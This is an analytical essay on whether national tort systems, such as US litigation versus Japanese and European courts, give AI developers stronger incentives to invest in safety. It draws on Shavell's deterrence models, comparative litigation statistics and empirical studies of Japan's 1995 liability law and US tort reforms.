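# National tort systems and the safety investment of AI developers

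## How lawsuits are supposed to make products safer

A tort is a civil wrong, other than a breach of contract, for which the injured person can sue for compensation. A careless driver who breaks a pedestrian's leg commits a tort. In many cases, a company also commits one if its water heater bursts and scalds the family that bought it. A country's tort system consists of the legal rules that determine when the driver or the company must pay, along with the courts, lawyers' fees, procedures and claiming habits that determine how often they actually do. "Tort culture" refers only to people's habits of claiming.

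Product liability is the branch of tort law that holds makers and sellers responsible for harm from defective products. *Punishing Robots* (Galasso and Luo, 2019) says the tort system has two purposes, to compensate injured people and to deter others from injuring them. Defects can lead to large payments, as when General Motors paid about $2.5 billion in penalties and settlements over faulty ignition switches linked to 124 deaths.

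Deterrence is the reduction in harm that comes from a maker's wish to avoid paying for it. Countries differ greatly in how often people sue over injuries and how much they collect, so if deterrence works, makers who expect to lose more in court should build safer products. The same should hold for AI developers, the firms that train AI models, and for deployers, which use those models in products or services. It matters most for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A developer's safety investment is the money, staff, computing power and time it spends to make harm less likely. Whether American juries lead developers to invest more in safety than German or Chinese judges do depends first on how liability works.

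### Negligence, strict liability and defects

Under negligence, or fault-based liability, a defendant pays only if it took less than reasonable care. American lawyers often explain "reasonable" with a formula from *United States v. Carroll Towing*, a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose in a harbor. Judge Learned Hand compared the burden of a precaution (B) with the probability of the accident (P) times the loss (L), and found liability where B < PL. The law review article *Efficiency, Fairness, and the Externalization of Reasonable Risks* states the comparison more precisely, weighing the cost of the precaution against the expected harm it would have avoided.

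Under strict product liability, a plaintiff must prove that a product was defective and that the defect caused harm, but need not prove carelessness. Justice Roger Traynor of California argued for this rule as a deterrent in a 1944 opinion about an exploding soda bottle, which the economist Jim Whitney reprints for students. Traynor wanted responsibility to fall "wherever it will most effectively reduce the hazards to life and health", even on a bottler that had not been careless. In 1965 the American Law Institute, a private body that drafts influential summaries of American law, endorsed strict liability for even careful sellers of unreasonably dangerous defective products. The vast majority of states have since adopted that rule, according to CALI's textbook chapter *Product Liability Based on Dangerous or Defective Condition*.

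A good deal then hangs on the word "defect". The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts*, which replaced the 1965 text, distinguishes three kinds:

- A manufacturing defect is a departure from the intended design, such as one truck that leaves the factory with a bad bolt.
- A design defect runs through the whole product line. It exists where a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk, and the lack of it leaves the product not reasonably safe.
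- A warning defect is a lack of reasonable instructions or warnings about a foreseeable risk.

The difference can decide a lawsuit. In a 2007 case that CALI reprints, a Texas driver blamed a crash on the rear axle of his new Ford pickup and won $215,380 from a jury. The state's supreme court ordered a new trial because nobody had asked the jurors whether the truck deviated from Ford's own specifications.

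Liability is fully strict only for manufacturing defects. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes American doctrine on design and warning defects as having drifted back towards negligence, since the plaintiff must point to a better design or a missing warning. Copies of an AI model are identical, so a claim against its developer would mostly concern design or warnings, where liability is not fully strict.

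### The maker's sum

Economists treat the choice of how much to spend on safety as a problem of minimizing total cost. In Shavell's (2005) version, in *Liability for Accidents*, a party that might cause harm spends x on care. The chance of an accident, p(x), falls as x rises, but each extra dollar reduces it by less. If an accident causes harm H, the total expected cost to society is x + p(x)·H, and the best level of care, x*, minimizes that total. A maker that pays for all the harm it causes bears this same total cost, so it chooses x* without being told to.

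Real makers expect to pay less than all of it, or occasionally more. Call the fraction they expect to pay through claims the recovery share, r. The maker then minimises

x + r·p(x)·H

and the lower r is, the less care it takes. An earlier paper, Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, has a direct ancestor of r in it. There the maker expects to pay q·min(H, y), where q is the probability that a victim sues and y is what the maker owns. Suppose the harm is $50m, the maker's assets are $30m and the chance of a suit is one half. The maker expects to pay $15m once the harm happens, so r is 0.3. Part of that gap arises because the maker is judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay the full damages and so not deterred by the part that nobody could ever collect.

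The chance of winning, the size of awards and the cost of defending a case are among the other factors that affect r. Punitive damages, which exceed the victim's loss and serve to punish and deter, can raise r above 1. Shavell thinks they are generally harmful but sees one good reason for them, which is to make up for the times a maker escapes liability. If a maker pays for only one in four of the harms it causes, damages of four times the harm make its expected payment equal to the harm.

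Suppose a precaution costs $2m and cuts the chance of a $50m harm from 10% to 2%. Expected harm falls from $5m to $1m, and this $4m saving makes the precaution worth taking. A maker with r = 0.8 saves $3.2m in expected payments, so it takes the precaution. A maker with r = 0.2 saves only $0.8m, so it does not, even though it may be just as competent and well-meaning. The threshold is r = 0.5, where the maker's saving equals the cost.

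A difference in r between countries doesn't always change what makers do. Makers with r = 0.6 and r = 0.9 both take this precaution, and both makers in the example would take one that achieved the same for $0.5m. The makers in the example would decide differently only on precautions of intermediate cost. A maker that sells a single design everywhere makes one decision for customers in all countries. If half the expected harm falls in a country where r is 0.8 and half where it is 0.2, the maker's overall r is 0.5, exactly the threshold for this precaution.

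### Where negligence and strict liability part

In the simplest setting, strict liability and negligence produce the same level of care. Under strict liability the maker pays for every accident, so it picks x*, the level at which the cost of care plus expected harm is lowest. Under negligence, the maker also picks x* if courts set the standard of care there. Spending more would be a waste, because x* already frees it from liability. Spending less would make it liable for the whole expected harm, so its total cost would be higher than at x*. Shavell credits the result to a 1973 paper by Brown.

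If courts apply a negligence rule perfectly, a maker that takes the $2m precaution owes nothing for the 2% risk that remains. With a recovery share r below 1, the precaution therefore saves the maker r × $5m instead of r × $4m, and the recovery share needed to make it worthwhile drops to 0.4.

Courts do not apply the negligence standard perfectly, and some precautions never come before them. Shavell gives the example of how often a driver checks the mirror. Judges cannot observe this, so it cannot be part of the standard, and doing it does not help the driver in court under a negligence rule. Under strict liability, every useful precaution lowers the damages the driver can expect to pay, whether or not a court can observe it. For a software firm, the equivalent might be how hard its engineers look for failures before release, which is more difficult for a court to observe than whether they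 filed a test report.

The choice of rule also affects how much of a risky product people buy. *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980) illustrates this with taxis, whose drivers hit some pedestrians even when they are careful. Under negligence, careful drivers owe those pedestrians nothing, so fares are too low to cover the injuries and people take too many rides. Under strict liability, the fare includes the expected cost of injuries, and demand falls. In the worked example, the leftover risk is $1m, and only strict liability includes it in the price.

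Because courts can err, a maker unsure how its conduct will be judged may spend more than x* on safety, since a little extra care can greatly reduce the chance of an adverse verdict. Error can also lead makers to spend too little. Geistfeld (1997), in *Products Liability*, a survey for an encyclopedia of law and economics, points out that injured buyers often cannot tell beforehand whether a product was reasonably safe, and that proving it should have been different is expensive. Some therefore never sue, and some makers find negligence profitable. Strict liability makes cases easier for the plaintiff and the court, which needs to know only the harm and its cause. Its drawback, according to Geistfeld, is that compensation through lawsuits is an expensive form of insurance compared with a health policy. Shavell cites estimates that the system spends a dollar or more on administration for every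 dollar a victim receives.

### Regulators, buyers and reputation

Any effect of lawsuits adds to makers' other reasons to be careful, most obviously regulation, by which officials require precautions before anyone gets hurt. *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983) compares liability and regulation on four grounds: who knows more about the risk, whether the maker could pay for the harm, whether victims would sue, and what each method costs to run. Liability works better where makers understand their own risks better than officials can. It also costs little to run when accidents are rare, because courts act only after harm. Regulation works better where harm could exceed the maker's assets or is hard to trace, as with many health and environmental hazards.

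A numerical example in Shavell's companion paper shows how the choice between liability and regulation depends on firms' assets and their chance of being sued. The firms' accidents would cost between $10,000 and $100,000, and the regulator cannot tell the firms apart. The best uniform rule makes each firm spend $86.12 on care, which is too much for the safest and too little for the most dangerous. If firms have $70,000 in assets and a 65% chance of being sued, liability alone does better than that rule. If they have $60,000 and a 50% chance, regulation does better. In the first case, using both is best, with the required minimum lowered to $76, because the threat of suits leads the more dangerous firms to spend more than that. In the second case, liability is too weak to make any firm spend more than the required $86.12, so adding it to regulation has no effect.

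In some fields, American law removes the choice between regulation and lawsuits. Under preemption, a federal law or approval blocks claims under state law. Frontier AI had the opposite problem in 2024, a lack of rules. In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) would choose regulation over tort if they had to choose one, but they found little regulation of frontier development in the United States and saw lawsuits as a stopgap. They also thought courts were harder for industry to capture than a single agency and better able to judge new technology case by case.

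Buyers can also push makers toward safety. If customers knew how dangerous each product was, they would count the expected injury as part of its price, and makers would compete on safety even without liability. In Shavell's example, diners know how often restaurants in general cause food poisoning but cannot tell a clean kitchen from a dirty one. A restaurant that spends on hygiene cannot charge more for it, so no restaurant spends the money. Geistfeld adds that health insurance further weakens buyers' incentive to choose safer products, since insurers rarely raise a policyholder's premium for buying risky ones. Buyers also have little reason to pay for the safety of strangers, such as a bank customer robbed by a fraudster using a chatbot.

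Reputation gives firms some incentive to make products safe, because brands that want repeat customers need to keep them safe and reasonably satisfied. But consumers learn slowly from experience when accidents are rare. In Geistfeld's example, an unsafe product doubles the risk of injury from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000, and a consumer could use it for a very long time without noticing. Polinsky of Stanford and Shavell of Harvard Law School nevertheless argued in 2010 that product liability adds little to regulation and market forces for widely sold products. The effects of lawsuits and reputation are also hard to separate. Studies that Geistfeld reviews found that news of a product suit or recall reduced firms' share value by more than the suit or recall itself cost them, so lawsuits may work partly by giving buyers information.

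*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) applies this reasoning to AI with a game-theoretic model. One provider sells access to a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it as a booking assistant. When the assistant gives a customer bad legal advice, only the agency suffers. Competition drives the agencies to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profit. The provider may spend too little, because it gains from its own safety work only through the access fees it can negotiate. The outcome is similar in an extension where the provider is also liable, presumably because the fees adjust to whoever bears the cost. The model excludes catastrophic risks, so the result concerns everyday errors, which are also the most likely to reach a court.

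### The argument in five premises

The argument that tougher tort systems produce safer AI depends on five premises, and it fails if any of them is false. The following sections test these premises against the long record of cars, medical devices and medicines, and then turn to AI.

1. **Expected court costs differ by country.** The litigation rate, the number of lawsuits per head of population or per injury in a given period, is the visible part of this. What enters the maker's sum is r, which also depends on what victims collect. A country with few suits and reliable payment could have a higher r than its reputation suggests.

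2. **Makers answer those costs with safety spending, not with insurance, lawyers or withdrawal.** In a 1987 survey of 101 senior American executives that Geistfeld reports, over half said that liability had led their company to add safety features, and about 20% that it had kept a new product off the market. Insurance need not blunt the incentive if premiums follow risk, but in the 1970s they rarely did. Suits cost even a fully insured firm something in staff time and reputation, as Galasso and Luo note.

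3. **Regulators and reputation would not have produced the same spending.** If a safety rule already compels the $2m precaution, a difference in r between two countries changes nothing about it.

4. **A country's law reaches the developers whose products do harm there.** A high r in one country means little to a developer with no assets there and no need of its customers.

5. **AI harms are ones that courts can trace, price and collect.** A person who loses a bank login to a fraudster may never learn that an AI system helped, as van der Merwe and colleagues point out. Even when the victim does learn it, several firms may stand between the developer and the harm. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies Shavell's framework to that chain: any party that could reduce the risk but bears none of the loss will underinvest, and no jurisdiction has yet divided the liability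 deliberately.

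## Why some countries sue far more than others

Lawsuit counts seem to confirm the first premise, that makers expect to pay more through some countries' courts than through others'. Americans file about 80,000 product liability suits a year and the Japanese perhaps 100 to 300, according to Ramseyer (2013), in *Liability for Defective Products*. Adjusted for population, Americans are roughly 110 to 330 times as likely to sue over a product. Ramseyer adds that most countries are closer to Japan than to the United States.

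But a count of suits is a poor guide to what a maker expects to pay, and people often run four different quantities together. The litigation rate counts suits. The claiming share, c, is the fraction of injured people who ask for compensation at all, whether from a court, an insurer or the manufacturer itself. Award size, a, is what a successful claimant collects as a fraction of the harm. The recovery share r puts c and a together with the fraction of claims that succeed, s, and the maker's own legal costs, d, again as a fraction of the harm:

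r = c·s·a + d

The litigation rate is not part of the formula for r, the share of injured people's total losses that injurers pay. If 10% of injured people in one country claim, all by suing, and half of them win twice their loss, r is 0.1, leaving legal costs aside. If 60% claim in another country, and nine in ten of them settle without suing for 70% of their loss while the rest get nothing, r is about 0.38 even though there are no lawsuits.

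### Counting suits and counting costs

Ramseyer was testing ideas that Mathias Reimann, a comparative lawyer at the University of Michigan, had drawn from reports and articles on 45 countries. Reimann suspected that the rules on paper do not explain why people sue more often in some countries than in others. Ramseyer agrees, since American and Japanese product liability law are quite close. *Product Liability in a Global Context*, an article on the spread of European rules, also supports this view. Many countries copied the European Community's 1985 directive, which makes producers strictly liable for defects, and in most of them people went on suing about as often as before.

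Japan copied it too, for goods delivered from July 1995. Nottage's *Japan*, an overview for the British Institute of International and Comparative Law, counts 11 product liability cases in Japan's law reports for 1990–94 and 47 for 1995–99. Even after this increase, reported cases averaged fewer than ten a year.

The gap between the two countries is much smaller when the count includes every kind of civil suit. The table gives figures from *Comparative Litigation Rates* (Ramseyer and Rasmusen, 2010), compiled from court statistics, mostly for 2006 to 2009. It also includes estimates of total tort costs by the consulting firm Towers Perrin, which the paper reproduces.

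| Country | Civil suits per 100,000 people | Tort costs as a share of GDP, 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 5,806 | 2.23% |
| England (UK for tort costs) | 3,681 | 0.69% |
| France | 2,416 | 0.74% |
| Japan | 1,768 | 0.80% |
| Australia | 1,542 | – |
| Canada | 1,450 | – |
| Italy | – | 1.70% |
| Germany | – | 1.14% |

Americans file 3.3 times as many civil suits per head as the Japanese, but most of the American suits are not about injuries. Torts made up about 6% of new civil cases in 2006 in American state courts with a single trial level. Countries also differ in what counts as a case and in how often creditors need to go to court. A pawnbroker keeps the pawned item when a customer defaults, while a credit card company has to sue, so a country that moves from pawnshops to credit cards gets more lawsuits without anyone becoming more quarrelsome. Another compilation, by the legal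 scholar Christian Wollschläger in 1998, puts Germany well ahead of the United States, with 123.2 cases per 1,000 people against 74.5. Law Department Management Blog's *Everyone thinks the U.S. is the most litigious* reports these figures but warns that its writer had not checked the method.

Road accidents allow a closer comparison, because the number of deaths is a rough measure of how many serious injuries people could sue over. In 2004 Japan had 1.05 traffic suits for every road death. Ramseyer and Rasmusen found 12 in the fifteen American states and one territory with usable data. Rates varied even more within America, from 3 in Mississippi to 50 in New Jersey. Americans sue about three times as often as the Japanese overall, eleven times as often over car crashes, and more than a hundred times as often over products. A general tendency to sue would not explain why the gap differs so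 much by type of claim. Mass disputes may account for some of the difference, since 15,000 of the 77,000 tort claims filed in federal courts in one year concerned asbestos.

The cost estimates come closer to r, but they are weak evidence. Towers Perrin built its American series from insurance premium data and explained how. It published no method for other countries, and Ramseyer and Rasmusen say they "do not endorse" the figures. The totals cover harm of every kind, including malpractice and car crashes. The Manhattan Institute's *Greater Justice, Lower Cost* puts American tort costs at $247 billion in 2006, or $825 a person. As a share of GDP, it says, these costs were double Germany's and more than three times France's or Britain's. The Manhattan Institute is a think tank and was arguing for a change in the rules on lawyers' fees. Its ratios match those of Towers Perrin, so they probably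 come from the same estimate. Ramseyer and Rasmusen also have strong views, and call class actions "a particular scourge".

Even so, the countries in the table with more suits per head do not always have larger tort bills. Japan has fewer than half as many suits per head as England but, if Towers Perrin's figures are roughly right, a slightly larger tort bill.

### What American procedure adds

If the written rules are similar, the difference must come from how people bring claims and what happens to those claims. Ramseyer (2012), in *Products Liability and Product Safety*, notes that Japan adopted strict liability without any of the bad side effects that critics blame on it in America, and suspects that American procedure causes them.

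American injury lawyers usually work for a contingency fee, taking a share of the winnings and nothing if the case fails. As a result, more of the injured people who could not pay by the hour make claims. The arrangement does less for people with small injuries, because a third of a small award will not cover the lawyer's time.

Each side in an American case also pays its own lawyer, win or lose. In the vast majority of other countries, the loser pays both sides' lawyers, according to *Assessing the Effects of a “Loser Pays” Rule*. The American rule makes it cheaper to bring a weak claim for a large sum, which raises r for such claims. It lowers r for small, strong claims, because fees use up the award. Japan's rule favors plaintiffs more than either of these. According to Nottage, a winning plaintiff in a tort case can recover reasonable lawyers' fees, while a losing one does not pay the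 other side's. The fee rule therefore cannot explain why so few people sue in Japan.

Discovery lets each side demand the other's documents and question its staff under oath before trial. A plaintiff who claims a design was unsafe often needs the maker's own test results, so discovery raises s. It also raises d, since the maker pays people to search its files. Japanese judges have sometimes made up for a plaintiff's lack of evidence by presuming that the maker was careless. In 1994 a court in Osaka did this to Matsushita after one of its televisions proved defective, and the owner did not have to explain what had gone wrong inside.

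Juries affect the number of suits more clearly than they affect r. Suppose a trial would cost each side $20,000. If both expect an award of $100,000, the plaintiff will accept anything above $80,000 and the defendant will pay anything below $120,000, so they settle. If the plaintiff instead expects $150,000 and the defendant expects $60,000, the plaintiff will want at least $130,000 and the defendant will pay at most $80,000, so they go to trial. Ramseyer and Rasmusen argue that juries are harder to predict than Japan's career judges, which makes such disagreements more likely. A country with unpredictable courts will have more lawsuits even if its average award is the same.

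Class actions directly raise the claiming share, r. In Ramseyer and Rasmusen's example, a factory carelessly does $1 million of damage to nearby land. A single owner would sue or settle for about that sum, but if a thousand owners had each lost $1,000, none would find a lawsuit worth its cost, and the factory would pay nothing. A class action lets one lawyer sue for all of them unless they opt out, which raises r from zero to near 1. When Ramseyer and Rasmusen wrote, few countries outside the United States allowed class actions, but several in Europe have since added collective actions.

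The same paper criticizes class lawyers for settling for large fees and small payments to their clients. That is bad for the clients, but deterrence depends on what the maker pays, not on who receives it. A more serious objection is that defendants may pay whether or not they did anything wrong. Investors filed more than 3,400 federal class actions over share prices between 1995 and 2010 and won something at trial in 11 of them, yet companies settled about 60% of such suits. If a maker would have to pay a claim however safe its product was, the payment adds to its legal bill but is the same at every level of x, the maker's spending on care, so it gives the maker no reason to spend more. These were securities suits, though, and settlements over injuries may depend more on whether the defendant was at fault.

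Punitive damages raise *a*, sometimes far above 1. Most of the $2.86 million that a New Mexico jury awarded a woman burned by McDonald's coffee was punitive; the judge cut the total to $650,000, and the two sides settled. Japanese courts refuse to award punitive damages because they see punishment as a matter for criminal law. *Exporting United States Tort Law* (2011), an article from a law firm that defends companies, describes how American practices have spread abroad, including punitive damages to Argentina, conditional lawyers' fees to England and class actions to Brazil and China.

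Public insurance leaves victims with less to sue for. *Product Liability*, by Bussani, Sebok and Infantino, describes how Sweden and Finland set up public compensation schemes for injuries from the 1970s onward, after which product suits became marginal. It is uncertain how much of the gap between countries this explains. A study quoted in *U.S. Litigation Costs Ranked as No.1 in the World* estimated that liability costs in Europe would be 33% higher if European governments spent as little as the American one, and attributed most of the remaining difference to the legal environment. That increase would raise Germany's liability costs from 1.14% of GDP to about 1.5%, still well below the American 2.23%. Public insurance also need not lower r if the insurer recovers its costs from the maker, as a German public health insurer tried to do with the medical device maker Boston Scientific in a case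 that reached the EU's highest court.

### Why the Japanese sue so little

The oldest explanation is tort culture. The Tokyo law professor Yoshiyuki Noda wrote in a widely used textbook that "Japanese do not like law", and *The Path for Japan?* (Easton, 2000), a student's comparison with Britain and America, still attributed lasting differences to culture. Nottage's *The Cultural (Re)Turn in Japanese Law Studies* sorts the theories that followed this cultural explanation. In 1978 John Haley pointed out that the Japanese had sued more before the Second World War than after it, which a deep-rooted dislike of courts would not explain. Haley blamed the state for keeping lawyers scarce and procedure slow. For most of the post-war period the government passed only 1 to 3% of candidates in the national bar examination, and in 2010 Japan had 23 lawyers per 100,000 people, against nearly 400 in the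 United States. Frank Upham went further, arguing that officials and business leaders deliberately steered disputes away from the courts.

Ramseyer (2015) argues nearly the opposite in *Second-Best Justice*, that the Japanese seldom sue because they trust the courts and can predict what judges will do. The best evidence comes from traffic accidents. Traffic cases swamped the courts in the 1960s, so Tokyo judges worked out standard formulas for damages and shared fault and published them. Traffic suits fell from 11,620 in 1970 to 3,484 in 1980, a drop of 70%, while road deaths fell by 45%. A 1989 study by Ramseyer and Minoru Nakazato found that nearly all families with a legal claim over a road death received money from the driver's insurer, on average about as much as a court would have awarded.

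Defective products are a harder case for this theory. Dernauer (2016), reviewing *Second-Best Justice*, notes that on Ramseyer's own account the Japanese rarely make product claims out of court either. Ramseyer argues that modern products injure few people, and that Americans file many of their suits because American courts reward false claims. Dernauer replies that German judges also use published tables, outcomes there are at least as predictable and the courts do not reward fraud, but people sue many times more often than in Japan. Lawsuits by Japanese borrowers also fit the theory poorly. Under the theory, borrowers and lenders should have settled once the Supreme Court had made it clear that lenders must return overpaid interest. Instead, 144,468 of the 235,508 new cases in Japan's district courts in 2008 were about overpaid interest. Predictable courts lead to settlements only if the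 defendant also believes that the claimant will sue.

Nottage blames barriers to the courts, and the record of product cases partly supports this. Japan's law reports contain 28 cases about cars from 1965 to 1994, and Nottage finds only one win against the actual manufacturer under the old negligence rules. In 1994, an Italian diplomat won a case over bicycle handlebars that had broken twice, after two years of work by twelve lawyers. The court awarded ¥1,800 for new handlebars plus the cost of fitting them, ¥200,000 for pain and suffering, and ¥50,000 towards legal fees, for which the plaintiff had claimed ¥850,000. As access to the courts improved from the late 1990s, more people sued over products and many of them won. This makes it unlikely that everyone with a good claim was already being paid, although the new liability law arrived at about the same time and may partly explain the change.

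Tom Ginsburg and Glenn Hoetker tested the theories statistically in 2006. According to Nottage, their results largely support Haley: litigation depended on the capacity of the courts, especially the number of judges, and city dwellers were no more likely to sue than anyone else. Ramseyer and Rasmusen give a reason to be cautious about such results. American states with more judges also have more suits, but this could be because governments appoint more judges where people sue more, or because people sue more when more judges shorten the wait.

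This disagreement matters for makers because it is about r. If Ramseyer is right, people with good claims in Japan get paid, and much of the extra American cost comes from weak claims that a safer product would not prevent. If Nottage is right, some good claims in Japan go unpaid, and American makers have a stronger reason to take care. To tell which is right, researchers would have to follow people hurt by similar products in both countries and record how many had a good claim, how many pursued it and what they collected. Ramseyer and Nakazato did roughly this for Japanese road deaths, where the injury is easy to establish and the driver is almost always insured. A person burned by a faulty heater would find the injury harder to establish and would be less likely to be claiming against someone insured.

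The suit count can understate r in other ways too. Consumer centres and industry bodies in Japan settle many complaints before anyone files a suit. Before 1995, Japan also had a voluntary scheme, described in *Products Liability through Private Ordering* (Ramseyer 1996), that let buyers pay more for a product whose maker accepted strict liability. State compensation helps the victim but does not raise r unless the state recovers the money from the maker.

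The premise therefore holds, but expected costs probably differ far less than the number of lawsuits. By Towers Perrin's totals, American tort costs are about 2.8 times Japan's as a share of GDP. If r for products differed by as much, say 0.7 in the United States and 0.25 in Japan, only the American figure would exceed the 0.5 at which a maker takes the $2 million precaution from the earlier example. But part of the American 0.7 would be payments that a safer product could not have avoided, and only the rest would give a maker a reason to take the precaution.

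## Whether stricter liability made products safer in Japan and the United States

Premise 2 is that makers spend more on safety when they expect to pay more in court. Premise 3 is that regulators and reputation would not have led them to spend that money anyway. Comparing product injury rates across countries where makers expect to pay different amounts would prove little about either premise, because countries with more lawsuits also differ in many other ways that affect safety.

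Differences in income, regulation and accident reporting make it hard to isolate the effect of liability law on product safety. Viscusi (2012) notes in *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer?* that Americans became less willing to accept risk as they grew wealthier, so a rich country might have safe products whatever its courts did. Reporting rules also affect accident counts. In Japan, a manufacturer or importer that learns of a serious accident with a consumer product has ten days to report it to the Consumer Affairs Agency, according to Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2025* (2025), a guide for lawyers. A country that introduces such a duty will record more accidents the following year even if its products are no more dangerous.

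Accidents also cause lawsuits. Suppose two countries have the same recovery share r, but one has twice as many faulty heaters. That country will have about twice as many burned customers and lawsuits, and a researcher who compared the two would wrongly conclude that lawsuits make heaters less safe.

Comparing American states tends to hide any effect that liability has on design because, as Ramseyer points out, the states share one product market. They otherwise seem better suited to comparison, since they have different tort rules but the same federal regulators. If a maker sells a single design nationwide, and a state with 5% of its sales changes the law so that r there rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the maker's overall r rises only from 0.5 to 0.52. The maker would hardly change the design, and if it did, buyers in the other 49 states would get the safer version too.

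### Japan's new rule in 1995

Japan avoids that problem because a single law covers its whole national market. In July 1994 its parliament passed the Products Liability Act, which took effect a year later and let plaintiffs recover damages without proving negligence.

Ramseyer treated Japan's 1995 move to strict liability as a natural experiment, comparing product safety before and after a change the researcher did not control. If strict liability makes manufacturers more careful, products should have become safer, but Ramseyer found that they did not. Ramseyer argues that consumers in rich countries usually know how much safety they want, and that the sellers who provide it thrive, whatever the law requires. Ramseyer adds that most American data also suggest that moving from negligence to strict liability did not make products safer.

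A comparison of one country with its own past has no control group. If strict liability had made products slightly safer while people began reporting more accidents, the two changes could have cancelled out in the accident figures. The Act also covered only goods delivered after it took effect. Heaters and bicycles already in Japanese homes stayed under the old rule, so any benefit would have appeared slowly as owners replaced them.

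A bigger problem is that the Act changed less than its text suggests. Marcuse (1996), in *Why Japan's New Products Liability Law Isn't*, described how Japanese judges had already moved the negligence rule close to strict liability. In contract cases, for example, they presumed that the seller had been negligent unless the seller proved otherwise. According to Nottage, they also demanded a high standard of care from the makers of food and medicines. Marcuse argued that the Act largely codified such rulings and kept the obstacles to suing, including upfront retainers and court fees and the lack of discovery. Pagliaro and Green (1997), in *Japan's 1995 Product Liability Law*, also expected little change in practice.

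How much a stricter rule raises r depends on how many injured people claim. Suppose that only 5% claim, that winners collect 80% of their loss, and that the new rule raises the share of successful claims from 50% to 80%. Leaving legal costs aside, r rises from 0.02 to 0.032, which is too small a change to make a manufacturer redesign a product. If half of the injured claimed, r would rise from 0.2 to 0.32, which could change some design decisions. Since product suits stayed rare in Japan after 1995, Japan was probably much closer to the first case. Deterrence theory predicts almost no effect in that case, so finding none is not evidence against the theory.

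Ramseyer suspects that Japan escaped the bad side effects of strict liability because it lacked American procedure. If so, it may have missed the benefits for the same reason. The Japanese case is good evidence that a new liability statute does not make products safer on its own, but much weaker evidence of what American-style litigation would have done.

### American states that limited lawsuits

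American states, by contrast, have mostly moved toward limiting liability. When liability insurance became expensive in the mid-1980s, many passed "tort reforms", laws that limit suits or awards. Viscusi counts 12 states that did so in 1985, 22 in 1986 and 12 in 1987. If the threat of lawsuits deters carelessness, deaths should have risen in those states after the reforms.

*Tort Reform and Accidental Deaths* (Rubin and Shepherd, 2007) estimated that state reforms to liability law led to 24,000 fewer accidental deaths overall. It tracked accidental death rates, excluding road deaths, in states with and without each reform from 1981 to 2000. Death rates were lower where states had capped awards for pain and suffering, required stronger evidence for punitive damages, or limited product liability. They were higher where states had changed the collateral source rule, which stops courts from deducting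 a victim's insurance payments from an award. Rubin and Shepherd argue that lower liability costs make medicines, safety equipment and medical care cheaper, so people buy more of them, and that people who expect less compensation may also take more care.

*Tort Reform and Motor Vehicle Deaths* (Rubin and Shepherd, 2006), by the same two economists, found instead that the reforms of 1980 to 2000 led to about 7,500 more road deaths. Requiring stronger evidence for punitive damages went with fewer deaths off the road and more deaths on it, while the reverse was true of collateral source reform. Car insurance affects how people drive, which may explain the difference, but a result that changes direction between types of accident is a weak basis for a general rule.

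A reform in one state barely changes the costs of a company that sells nationally, so it should have little effect on the company's prices or designs. If the reforms did save lives, they probably did so mostly through doctors, hospitals and other local businesses. States also choose when to pass reforms, and whatever led them to do so may have affected accidents as well. Public Citizen, an advocacy group that was defending the right to sue, called an early version of the work "junk science" in *New Report Claiming Connection Between Cutting Legal Rights and Accidental Deaths* (2005).

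Medical malpractice should make a cleaner test, because a surgeon works in one state and answers to that state's law. The test first requires knowing whether caps on damages reduce what doctors and hospitals pay, and researchers disagree about how much they do. *An Empirical Study of the Impact of Tort Reforms on Medical Malpractice* (Avraham, 2007) examined more than 100,000 malpractice payments from 1991 to 1998 and found that caps on pain and suffering damages reduced the number of payments a year. *Medical Malpractice Reform* (Helland, Jena and Seabury, 2014) estimated that such caps reduce payments by 15%, with large differences between medical specialties.

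Sharkey (2005) examined jury verdicts from counties in 22 states and found that caps had no significant effect on total compensatory damages. Sharkey attributes this to a "crossover" effect, in which limiting one kind of damages shifts more of the award to another, such as lost earnings.

All three studies measured money rather than injuries, so they cannot show whether patients came to more harm. They do show that some reforms may change incentives very little. A 15% cut in payments would lower an r of 0.4 to 0.34, and if Sharkey is right, the change could be close to zero. A study that found no extra injuries after a cap would then have the same weakness as the Japanese experiment.

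### Rising costs and small planes

American liability costs did rise steeply in the 1970s and 1980s, which gives a stronger test. George Priest, a law professor, compared accident statistics with the growth of product litigation and found no visible effect. In *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability*, Polinsky and Shavell rely partly on this work but concede that Priest's figures covered whole classes of accidents, including many unrelated to product defects. If defects caused 5% of accidental deaths and lawsuits prevented a fifth of those, total deaths would fall by only 1%, too little to distinguish from normal variation.

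Priest also noticed that liability insurance premiums jumped at times when products had not become more dangerous. This is useful to researchers because it means that accidents were not driving the costs. But it weakens deterrence, because a manufacturer whose premiums rise for reasons unrelated to its products cannot use them to tell which products to fix.

General aviation, meaning aircraft with fewer than twenty seats that do not fly scheduled airline routes, avoids Priest's problem. Federal investigators examine every civil aircraft accident, so the counts are good, and a few manufacturers bear the costs. Polinsky and Shavell describe two studies of the industry, by Andrew Craig and Robert Martin. Manufacturers' spending on defending and paying product claims rose from $24 million in 1976 to $210 million in 1986. Liability costs per death rose from about $17,000 in 1977 to about $223,600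 in 1985. The fatal accident rate had been falling for decades, and it did not fall any faster as these costs rose. Martin found that it fell steeply from 1950 to 1969, before manufacturers faced strict liability, and more slowly from 1970 to 1989.

The slowdown itself proves little, because an accident rate that has already fallen a long way is harder to reduce further. But a nearly ninefold increase in costs with no visible improvement makes it hard to believe that liability strongly influenced safety in this industry.

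A 2008 study by Randy Nelson and James Drews, which Polinsky and Shavell also cite, found that strict liability raised the accident rate for planes. New planes sold less well, so pilots kept flying older, more dangerous ones. This is a serious problem for premise 2, because a manufacturer can respond to lawsuits by raising its prices without changing its product, and customers who can't afford the new price keep the old machine.

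### What liability does to research budgets

Viscusi and Michael Moore looked at a stage before accidents, comparing what firms paid for liability with what they spent on research and new products. According to Viscusi's summary of their two studies, spending on new technology rises with liability costs while those costs are low. The effect then tapers off, and where injury claims cost a great deal relative to sales, more liability goes with less research. At that point, a firm's most attractive choice is often to withdraw a product or never launch it.

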